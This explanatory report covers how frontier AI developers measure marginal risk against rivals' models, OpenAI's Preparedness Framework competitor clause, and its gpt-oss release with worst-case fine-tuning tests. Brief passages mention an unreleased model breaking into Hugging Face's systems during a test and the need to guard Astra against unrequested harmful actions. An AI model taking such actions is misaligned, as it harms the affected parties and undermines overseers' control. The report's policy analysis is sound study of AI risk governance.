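# Judging an AI Model by How Much Risk It Adds to Rivals' Models

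## What marginal risk is and what it is measured against

Marginal risk is the risk with a given AI model minus the risk in some comparison situation, such as a world without that model. Companies that build the most capable models, often called frontier models, use the idea when they decide how strongly to protect a new model and whether to release it. Several of them compare the new model with a competitor's. They reason that if someone else already offers similar dangerous abilities with weak protections, another weakly protected model adds little risk.

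Such decisions fall under a company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic and OpenAI published early frameworks in late 2023, according to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both companies belong. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen organisations with a framework by October 2025. Their brief, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit in London. The frameworks concentrate on a few severe dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that act against human intentions or rapidly improve themselves.

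Most frameworks follow an "if-then" structure. The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. One of Meta's examples is PhD-level proficiency in biology, in a scenario where a model helps someone develop a biological weapon. The "then" is a set of safeguards that reduce the model's risk: training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, restricting who gets access, and preventing theft of its weights (the trained parameters, which let anyone with a copy and enough hardware run the model). Once the safeguards are in place, the developer judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. Developers compare their models with other companies' models mainly at this stage.

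### Absolute, marginal and total risk

Safety engineers usually express risk as the severity of a harm combined with its likelihood. A model's absolute risk is all the risk it poses, without subtracting the risk that already exists. Older industries set limits on absolute risk directly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Total risk, which some authors call ecosystem risk, is the risk to society from all AI systems together. Total risk can be very high even when a model's marginal risk is small, so a low marginal risk is no evidence about total risk.

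A little arithmetic shows why developers find marginal risk easier to work with. Suppose that N people attempt some harmful act in a year, that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each success does harm H. The expected harm is N × p × H, and an estimate of absolute risk needs all three numbers. For a biological attack nobody has a good value for N, the plausible values of H lie very far apart, and there is almost no history to fit either of them to. Researchers can get at something closer to p. They give one group of volunteers the internet and another group the internet plus the model, set both the same task, and compare how often each succeeds. The gap is the model's uplift, the extra help it gives someone attempting the task. If N and H are the same with and without the model, the ratio of the two success rates is also the ratio of the expected harms, and the researchers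 never had to estimate N or H. (They do have to assume that the model does not tempt more people to try.)

Williams and colleagues give much the same reason, that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so there is little evidence for estimating absolute probabilities, but a comparison can still be meaningful. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to more ordinary uses of AI. It considers an organisation that wants to replace an existing process with an AI system and often cannot find out how accurate either one is, because the true outcomes arrive late, cost too much to collect or never become known.

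Estimates of absolute risk exist, but they depend heavily on assumed inputs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the expected harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks in dollars. By its estimate, as of June 2026, the harm from public access to the most advanced models exceeds the proposed limit, while the harm from purely internal use is clearly below it. The paper describes the calculation as illustrative, and its next step is to replace the assumed values with historical data and audited measurements of how well safeguards perform.

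Marginal risk is harder to estimate in deaths or dollars, because that requires N and H. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the modellers first use historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement to estimate the risk in a scenario without language models, then estimate what the models add. This takes one more estimate than absolute risk does. Reporting only the ratio avoids the extra work, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns against reporting an increase that way, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Developers mostly have only a difference in how well people or models do on test tasks, which they treat as a stand-in for a difference in risk.

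If a danger could not exist without AI, such as an AI system escaping human control, its marginal risk against a world without AI equals its absolute risk. Cyberattacks happened before AI, so their marginal risk is only the increase over that earlier level.

### The choice of baseline

The comparison situation is the baseline, and developers have at least five to choose from.

- **No AI.** People have the internet, textbooks and ordinary software. Studies of uplift in biology and cyber typically compare a model with internet search, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes.
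- **The models of an earlier year.** The usual choice is 2023. This is a fixed baseline, tied to a date, so new releases do not change it.
- **The developer's own previous model.** This shows what an upgrade adds, and the UK's AI Security Institute used it in 2024 when it tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- **Human performance.** Evaluators compare the model with how well people do on the same task.
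- **A rival's model.** Developers who take the most capable or least protected models now available as their baseline have a moving baseline, which shifts with each release.

An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline affects the measured marginal risk. People attempting a dangerous task succeed 10% of the time with the internet alone, 20% with 2023 models, 45% with the developer's previous model and 50% with a rival's model. With the developer's new model, they succeed 52% of the time.

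| Baseline | Success rate without the new model | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, internet only | 10% | 42 points |
| Models of 2023 | 20% | 32 points |
| Developer's previous model | 45% | 7 points |
| Rival's model | 50% | 2 points |

The new model is the same in every row. A company that counted anything above five points as a meaningful increase would call for more safeguards under the top three baselines and let the model through under the last. (A human baseline would need a further number, such as how often a trained specialist succeeds without AI.)

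The 50% in the last row is right only if people attempting the task can get that much help from the rival's model despite its safeguards. If the rival's refusals and monitoring worked perfectly, its model would give them no help and would drop out of the comparison, however capable it was. A developer who uses this baseline therefore needs to know both what the rival's model can do and how well the rival protects it.

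Published policies are often unclear about which row of the table applies. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a workshop paper, separates a "pre-AI" baseline, which allows only something like the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Its review of developers' policies found that they did not consistently specify which baseline they used. The paper also warns that a series of releases can each look safe against a post-AI baseline while the risks accumulate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* had raised the ambiguity a year earlier, along with the question of whether a company should also count the models it expects its competitors to release. If companies did so, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

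Other fields also accept judging risk by comparison with what already exists. In European transport regulation, a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But GAMAB sets a minimum standard for new systems, whereas an AI company can use the comparison with a rival to justify protecting its model less than it had planned. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The nearest precedent they offer is research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory working on a virus that many others already hold may add little risk. But those laboratories, unlike frontier AI developers, work under strict regulatory oversight.

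### Where the idea came from

In AI, the term comes mainly from a debate about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. In October 2023, President Biden ordered a government report on their benefits and risks. The same month, researchers at MIT published a study of what a malicious user could learn from such models about making pandemic pathogens, and concluded that policymakers should avoid letting model weights spread. They did not check how much of that information was already on the internet. RAND, a research institute, and OpenAI later made that comparison and found that people with a language model were not significantly better at finding the information than people with the internet alone. Both tested models of that period, so their results may not hold for later ones.

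Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a summary by the researchers who went on to develop the idea, treats the MIT study as a cautionary tale. Their full paper, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defines the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which they increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models (those a company keeps on its own servers) or existing technology such as web search. Some of the same researchers had already urged that way of thinking in a policy brief in December 2023. The paper turned it into six steps:

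1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist already, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

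Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and judged the analysis incomplete in six. This did not make the six studies wrong, but it meant they had not shown an increased risk. The team then analysed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated tools that find software vulnerabilities, since attackers had used such tools for decades and defenders could use the new ones too, but they stated that this assumed defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools. By contrast, they found considerable marginal risk and few plausible defences for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Image-editing software had made such images possible for years, but open models let people with no particular skill produce them of a specific person on a phone or laptop, and users could easily get round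 any built-in restrictions.

"Marginal" risk here means risk compared with that of closed models and other technology, and it is not necessarily small. Some early readers took "marginal" to mean "small", and one objected that a company that had lost $25 million to a deepfake of its finance chief would hardly call the risk low. The authors replied that they were making a comparison and had not claimed that the risk itself was minor.

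Kapoor and colleagues wanted to inform a public debate over whether releasing a model's weights adds danger, and they left AI takeover scenarios aside. They allowed for other baselines, including hypothetical ones. They also cautioned against assuming that closed models are safe, since the safeguards on those can fail too. A company that now measures marginal risk against a competitor's model is instead asking whether it may weaken its own protections, and it makes the estimate itself.

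*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls marginal risk central to many analyses and credits the concept to Kapoor and colleagues. But most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

### The case for comparing with rivals

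Williams and colleagues read at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025 as referring, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. The underlying claim is that a developer adds little to total risk by weakening its own safeguards if a rival's equally capable model is already poorly protected.

Suppose someone using the developer's new model would succeed 15% of the time with its safeguards and 52% of the time without them. Considering only the new model, the safeguards lower the success rate by 37 percentage points. But the rival's model is available with almost no protection, and anyone who finds the new model unhelpful can use that one and succeed 50% of the time. Removing the developer's safeguards therefore raises a determined attacker's success rate from 50% to 52%. Williams and colleagues, who go on to criticise the practice, grant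 that this reasoning is intuitive. But it assumes that attackers know about the rival's model and would switch to it, and that the developer has judged that model correctly.

A second motive is to save money and time. Williams and colleagues observe that none of the frameworks explicitly gives competitive disadvantage as a reason. The Frontier Model Forum comes close on its members' behalf, however, saying that a standard fixed at one date "could handicap development if other actors proceed with less stringent safeguards". Safeguards can be expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Strong safeguards can also benefit a company commercially, by attracting customers who want a supplier they trust and by preparing it for later regulation. Still, a developer that believes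 a costly safeguard adds 2 points of protection will see it as poor value, while one that believes it adds 37 may not, so the choice of baseline affects the commercial decision as well as the estimate of risk.

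## OpenAI's clause on rivals with weaker safeguards

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, calls its safety framework the Preparedness Framework. According to Williams and colleagues, the first version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), made no allowance for rivals with weaker safeguards. In the second version, released on 15 April 2025, OpenAI added a short section headed "Marginal risk", which lets it adjust the safeguards it requires when another developer has a comparably dangerous system with weaker safeguards. Such a provision is called a competitor clause.

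The framework covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Each has two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical threshold could create unprecedented routes to such harm. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development.

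A rival's release does not change these thresholds. In biology, for example, a model counts as High if it gives a novice meaningful help beyond what unlimited access to 2021's tools would provide. Because that baseline is fixed, a model that reaches High stays High even if competitors offer the same help. OpenAI considers competitors' models at the next stage, when it decides how much protection a High or Critical model needs.

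### The conditions

Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. The company therefore cannot act on a rumour or an impressive benchmark score. It also cannot relax its safeguards because it expects a rival to have such a system soon, since the rival must already have one.

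OpenAI does not define "comparable" or name a test, a standard of proof or an outside body that has to agree. The clause also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released, although in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI mentioned only rivals that release one. An attacker cannot switch to a model that its developer keeps inside the company, unless someone steals it, so a badly guarded internal model is a poor reason to relax a public model's safeguards against misuse.

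If OpenAI confirms such a case, it may adjust its requirements only in the capability area involved. For example, a competitor's weak safeguards against cyberattacks would not let OpenAI relax its own safeguards against biological weapons.

The next condition is that, in OpenAI's own assessment, the adjustment must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". This should keep safeguards in place wherever they still reduce risk, for instance because the rival's model is hard to obtain. Williams and colleagues treat this judgement as the third step of the comparison, and it depends partly on whether attackers would switch models. OpenAI does not quantify "meaningfully". Its definition of severe harm also narrows the condition. If weaker safeguards led to more attacks that each killed a few hundred people, the increase might not count.

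OpenAI must also acknowledge publicly that it is making the adjustment. Otherwise, outsiders would struggle to notice if it weakened its safeguards. A public acknowledgement gives employees, governments and journalists a chance to object. It also makes using the clause riskier for OpenAI. Williams and colleagues expect that lowering safeguards could damage public trust and increase a company's legal liability, because a company that has already recognised a risk and protected against it would find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. OpenAI doesn't say how much it would disclose or whether it would name the rival. The April 2025 announcement suggests that the acknowledgement would come before the change, but the framework sets no deadline.

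Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to back up that claim. OpenAI states in the clause that this is to avoid a race to the bottom. The condition does prevent one kind of race, in which two companies take turns undercutting each other's safeguards. If both followed it, the less protective company would never be allowed to lower its safeguards further.

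The requirement that OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than a rival's does not prevent a large drop. Suppose that OpenAI's model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and a rival's refuses 20%. OpenAI could reduce its rate to 25% and still be more protective by that measure, so only the condition on overall risk could prevent the drop. The two companies also can't be ranked on a single scale, since one may have stronger refusals while the other checks its customers' identities more strictly. OpenAI does not explain how it would decide which is more protective in such a case.

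Keeping the promise to share information could help attackers. If OpenAI published detailed proof that a rival's safeguards fail, attackers would know which model to use. They would also find it easier to get round OpenAI's own safeguards if it published detailed proof of how those work. OpenAI could show the evidence to a government or an independent evaluator in confidence, but it does not say who would receive it.

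OpenAI also sets no time limit on an adjustment and doesn't promise to reverse it if the rival improves its safeguards. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met each condition. Its Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by the company's leadership, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and can do so without the group. A committee of OpenAI's board can review that decision, and the full board can reverse it. Outside experts may contribute but have no veto.

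### A comparison that needs no announcement

OpenAI also routinely considers competitors' models when it reviews safeguards. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient, OpenAI has it consider how capable the model is and what harm it could do, how well the safeguards work, and the "baseline risk from other deployments". To assess that baseline, the group reviews other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds, along with any public evidence of how those companies protect them.

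None of the clause's conditions applies to this review. OpenAI does not have to confirm anything rigorously, and it does not have to announce that a rival's model influenced the outcome. How the two provisions fit together is unclear. Perhaps the review is only background, and any actual reduction has to go through the clause. But the text also permits another reading, on which the group could accept somewhat weaker safeguards as sufficient because competitors had already raised the baseline. On that reading OpenAI could do much of what the clause allows without the publicity. (OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, though it may redact or summarise it.)

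### What OpenAI would have to know

Williams and colleagues split the comparison with a rival into first determining whether the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold and then determining whether its safeguards are weaker. They observe that companies' frameworks do not explain how to do either.

The dangerous mistake at the first step is a false positive, in which a company overestimates the rival's model and relaxes its own safeguards in response to a threat that does not exist. This could easily happen if the company relied on the rival's publicity. Model cards and press releases may be incomplete or exaggerated, and may report results from tests that do not match the company's own.

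Even a developer with full access to a model can find it hard to tell whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections before it had determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that requires them. Anthropic called such evaluations "inherently challenging" and said they take longer as models get closer to a threshold. The ASL-3 announcement was therefore not proof of dangerous capability that a competitor could rely on, because Anthropic had not yet established that capability itself.

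OpenAI has had the same trouble. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. After more evaluations, it concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached that level.

In both cases the developer dealt with its uncertainty by assuming the worst and adding protection. If OpenAI is unsure whether a rival's model has crossed a threshold, however, the cautious choice is to assume that it has not and keep its own safeguards. OpenAI's demand for rigorous confirmation suggests this approach, although OpenAI never states it.

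OpenAI can test its own models more thoroughly than a competitor's. For its own, it tests a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available, and it still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. It would normally have only a paying customer's access to a competitor's closed model. If that model failed a dangerous task, OpenAI could not easily tell whether the cause was a lack of ability or the model's safety training.

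The main error to worry about at the second step is a false negative, where the company misses or underrates safeguards that the rival has. Williams and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. Companies keep some safeguards secret for security or commercial reasons, and other safeguards do not show in a model's behaviour. Two companies may also train their models by different methods and end up with equivalent protection, so the absence of a familiar technique is weak evidence that a rival's model is less protected.

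Monitoring is probably the hardest safeguard to see from outside. OpenAI counts it as a separate defence for when a model does not refuse. Automated systems and human reviewers look for harmful use and block the user before the harm grows too large. A researcher who gets dangerous instructions out of a rival's model has good evidence that its refusals are weak and that it has at least some of the dangerous capability, but does not learn whether the rival's monitoring would have caught a real attacker a day later.

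In the change log to its 2025 framework, OpenAI calls re-running capability tests on the protected model a "flawed approach" to measuring safeguards, and it now prefers to assess each safeguard separately. But an outsider assessing a competitor's closed system can do little besides re-run those tests.

Errors in the other direction are less worrying. If OpenAI fails to notice a careless rival, it keeps safeguards it might have relaxed, which costs money and makes its models somewhat less convenient to use. Only mistakes that make a rival look more capable or less careful can wrongly trigger the clause, and one is enough. Suppose five rivals have models past a threshold, all with safeguards comparable to OpenAI's, and OpenAI has a 10% chance of wrongly judging each one's safeguards to be weaker. If the errors are independent, the chance of misjudging at least one rival is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about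 41%. Real errors may well share a bias toward triggering the clause, since Williams and colleagues expect companies to overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors', especially under commercial pressure.

Williams and colleagues cite the 2025 joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic as an example of cooperation that could make the comparison more reliable. To settle the two questions, such an exchange would have to cover dangerous capabilities, ideally using versions of the models that don't refuse requests, and include some account of monitoring. It would also need the rival's consent, and the clause concerns rivals with weak safeguards, which have little reason to help a competitor document that weakness.

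Shared methods of evaluating safeguards would help too. The UK's AI Security Institute has proposed some, though Williams and colleagues could not tell whether developers commonly use them. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that it was working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's refusals. Such ratings would let a company compare its refusals with a rival's, even if they did not cover monitoring.

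The clause's requirement for rigorous confirmation looks very hard to meet for closed models but achievable for open-weight ones. OpenAI can download a rival's open-weight model, retrain it to stop refusing and run the same tests it uses on its own models. It made comparisons with other open models when it released its own, gpt-oss. It can also be fairly sure about the safeguards, since anyone else who downloads the model can also remove the refusals.

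### OpenAI's reasons and the critics

OpenAI defends the clause by arguing that a rival with poor safeguards would raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce risk. In the change log, OpenAI also presents the clause as a way of "reinforcing responsible practices across the industry", presumably because the company promises to keep stronger safeguards than the rival and to say openly what it is doing.

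One early review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version more sensibly organised than the old one and clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objected that OpenAI generally did not specify how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework was not "much of a commitment". This affects the clause too, because if the original requirement is vague, OpenAI can end up with weaker safeguards without formally lowering its requirements, and so have nothing to acknowledge. A review titled *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* attacked another change, the decision to handle the risk of mass persuasion outside the framework.

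Six months later, Williams and colleagues objected that a company can sincerely follow this reasoning and still be wrong about the facts, and that the least responsible developer ends up setting the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival partly answers the second objection, but OpenAI has no comparable answer to the first. Of all the conditions, outsiders could most easily check the public acknowledgement.

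### The clause since 2025

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model without further safeguards if its remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and the framework has no competitor clause making an exception when a rival is worse. But OpenAI sets that level itself, and it lists market analyses and "insights from other deployed models" among its sources of evidence.

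The new document did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described in its announcement as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The clause therefore remained company policy, although the new document, which was written for regulators, has no equivalent clause.

That August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework and wanted an approach that builds on the current one and goes beyond it. By then, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, and Astra appeared to be approaching the Critical threshold. Journalists described the planned change as a rewrite. The announcement included no new framework text and did not mention the clause, so it is unclear whether the clause will survive.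 According to Constantin, OpenAI plans to involve outside organisations in the revision, and in July it had dissolved the preparedness team that owned the framework.

Competitors did come up in the briefing for reporters. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* quotes the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". He was explaining why the company felt an urgent need to raise its standards, whereas a competitor clause makes rivals' progress a reason to lower them.

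OpenAI then released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. A small group of testers got to use them first, and the company planned to extend access to others doing defensive security work. OpenAI justified the restrictions by what Astra had done in expert-led tests, where it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The company also had to guard against Astra taking harmful actions nobody had asked for.

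Every comparison in that post is with OpenAI's own earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, in a set of tests designed to get round cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. The release-day *Safety overview* (2026) likewise compares Astra with Sol but not with any competitor's model. OpenAI was tightening its safeguards at the time and accepted delays and extra computing costs to do so.

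OpenAI was still using the framework's levels two months later. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI rated a specialised security model Critical and offered it only to selected customers, while the company was seeing more attempts at misuse. On 18 November, OpenAI described its safety process again in *Managing frontier AI risk*, under headings for research, internal deployment, external deployment and incident response, none of which refers to competitors.

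If OpenAI had invoked the clause for Astra, it would have had to acknowledge this publicly. Its four posts about the model between 7 August and 3 September contain no such acknowledgement, which is good evidence that it did not formally lower its requirements for Astra because of a rival. The Safety Advisory Group also reviews other companies' deployments for each release, and OpenAI can take that review into account without invoking the clause, so the posts are weaker evidence about whether the review affected its decision.

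## OpenAI's gpt-oss release and the comparison with other open models

On 5 August 2025, less than four months after adding its competitor clause, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The clause concerns the safeguards OpenAI requires for High and Critical models, and OpenAI had concluded that gpt-oss was neither, so the clause did not apply. OpenAI still compared the larger model with rivals' models and published the comparison in enough detail for outsiders to examine it.

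OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports the company's conclusion that an attacker could not modify gpt-oss-120b to reach the High threshold in either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. OpenAI also concluded that releasing the model would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models in general.

### What OpenAI tested

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests behind those answers. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests, but that figure means little once people have the weights, because they can remove the refusals. The researchers, all at OpenAI, therefore made gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity, then tested it. They imitated a skilled attacker who could spend millions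 of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

In biology, OpenAI compared the worsened version of gpt-oss with a version of its closed model o3 that does not refuse requests, and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking). In cybersecurity, it compared the model only with o3, so the study offers no evidence about whether gpt-oss added to the hacking abilities already available from open models.

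OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both areas. If the version of gpt-oss modified to be more dangerous did no better than o3, it was presumably below High too. The margin in biology may have been thin, though, because OpenAI had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High only weeks earlier.

Four of the biology tests came with scores from human experts:

| Biology test | Experts' score | Worsened gpt-oss |
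|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on biological threats | about 20% | Above the experts, below o3, level with the three open rivals |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | Below the experts, one point above o3, level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, clearly above the open rivals |

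(The experts' scores are not all the same kind of average. The 80%, for instance, is what a group of experts gets by taking its most common answer to each question.)

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology, ran four more biology tests with OpenAI. On average, the worsened gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528.

Differences of a point or two in these results mean very little. Wallace and colleagues warn that some of their tests have margins of error several points wide. They put the worsened model one point ahead of o3 on hands-on knowledge, but they used a near-final version of gpt-oss. The model card uses the released version and puts o3 first. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind OpenAI's closed model.

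In cybersecurity, the worsened model scored 3 points below o3 on professional-level hacking challenges. Neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network unaided. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. So many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but they would probably expose an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system.

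Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. They said this finding contributed to the decision to release it.

### Two separate arguments for release

OpenAI had two arguments for releasing gpt-oss. The first was that the model stayed below the High threshold even after OpenAI had done its best to make it dangerous. The second was that other open models could already do nearly as much in biology.

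The threshold argument would hold even if DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba had never released anything, because OpenAI's definition of High does not depend on what rivals offer, and the model it used as a yardstick, o3, is its own. The comparison argument would fail, because gpt-oss would then have been much more capable than the remaining open models. OpenAI could have compared it with closed models instead, since attackers sometimes get around those models' refusals, but the makers of closed models can monitor users and block them. An attacker with access to o3 is therefore worse off than one with an equally capable model on his own computer.

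Wallace and colleagues relied on both arguments when they judged the added risk to be small, and they do not say whether either would have been enough alone. Because a model below High does not need special safeguards, the comparison with rivals was an extra check. It might have stopped the release if the result had been bad, but it did not excuse OpenAI from any safeguard. This is a much safer use of a rival's model than the competitor clause, under which the comparison can only lower the requirements.

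The threshold argument depends on the quality of the tests. In biology, gpt-oss fell short of OpenAI's indicators for High mainly on troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures. OpenAI had asked SecureBio, METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked highly urgent. One urgent recommendation was to stop counting the test on published procedures towards the threshold, because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI declined, saying that dropping the test would leave a major gap. At the reviewers' urging, it had also added the test on unpublished procedures, which could not have been in a model's training data, and gpt-oss fell short of the experts there as well. That makes the result more believable, though both tests are written substitutes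 for laboratory work.

The researchers made gpt-oss more dangerous but didn't do the same to the rival open models, which an attacker could also modify. The comparison therefore probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss added, which strengthens the argument that it added little. When they compared the unmodified gpt-oss with its rivals on roughly equal terms, another open model scored at or near its level on most tests.

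They also assumed that only test scores matter, though they acknowledged that models might differ in other ways, such as how easy they are to run. OpenAI built the larger gpt-oss model to fit on a single high-end graphics processor and the smaller one to run with 16 gigabytes of memory. If a rival's model with the same score needs a rack of such processors, gpt-oss makes that ability available to more people.

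The baseline also changed during OpenAI's assessment. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out. According to OpenAI, the comparison with these newer models confirmed that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. SecureBio had already finished its tests by then, and the worsened gpt-oss had generally outperformed DeepSeek's model. OpenAI does not say what it would have decided if the two newer models had arrived a month later. But gpt-oss appeared to add more risk at the start of the assessment than at the end, because other companies had released new models in the meantime.

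### A release that cannot be withdrawn

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer cannot add safeguards or revoke access. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, describes such releases as one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release. Even a fix for an ordinary flaw reaches only users who choose to install it.

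A developer can therefore correct a mistaken decision to withhold a model by releasing it later, but it can't undo a release that turns out to be wrong. Wallace and colleagues list several ways a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. If a company learned this about a closed model after release, it could tighten access.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one safeguard that stays with the weights. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved several collections of biology-related data, but the effect was hard to detect. When the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than they would have expected. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI gives a more hopeful assessment of filtering. It cites later studies in which models trained on filtered data strongly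 resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge, but notes that filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it.

Wallace and colleagues say they gave more weight to the comparison with existing technology than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do so little after releasing this model. This is partly reasonable, since OpenAI could control only whether to release it. But the permanence of the release is at least as good a reason to examine absolute risk closely. The researchers accept this and want developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. They warn that a series of open releases could raise the frontier to High or Critical without any single clear jump.

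The gpt-oss release was itself a step in such a series, because from 5 August 2025 any developer preparing an open model could count gpt-oss among those already available. Open models stay in a moving baseline permanently, so the level they set can only rise, whereas a closed model can drop out if its developer withdraws it or protects it better.

### The case for openness

Open weights have large benefits, many of which depend on the same features that make the release risky. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need its weights. Hospitals and companies can run an open model on their own machines without sending private data to anyone, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt one. Defenders can use open models to look for flaws in their own software. gpt-oss nearly matched o3 on OpenAI's test of health conversations, which could matter where clinics cannot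 afford a closed service. By August 2025, developers had shared over 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

Those last figures come from Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an essay published less than four weeks after gpt-oss. Brooks, a fellow at Harvard, used to lead public policy at Stability AI, a company known for open image models. He argues that the law should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures would not reduce. He would require anyone seeking a restriction to present evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence. A frightening but speculative estimate would not be enough, just as it would not justify restricting electricity or the web. Brooks also points out that others besides the developer can prevent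 harm. For example, companies that synthesise DNA can refuse suspicious orders, and banks can block payments.

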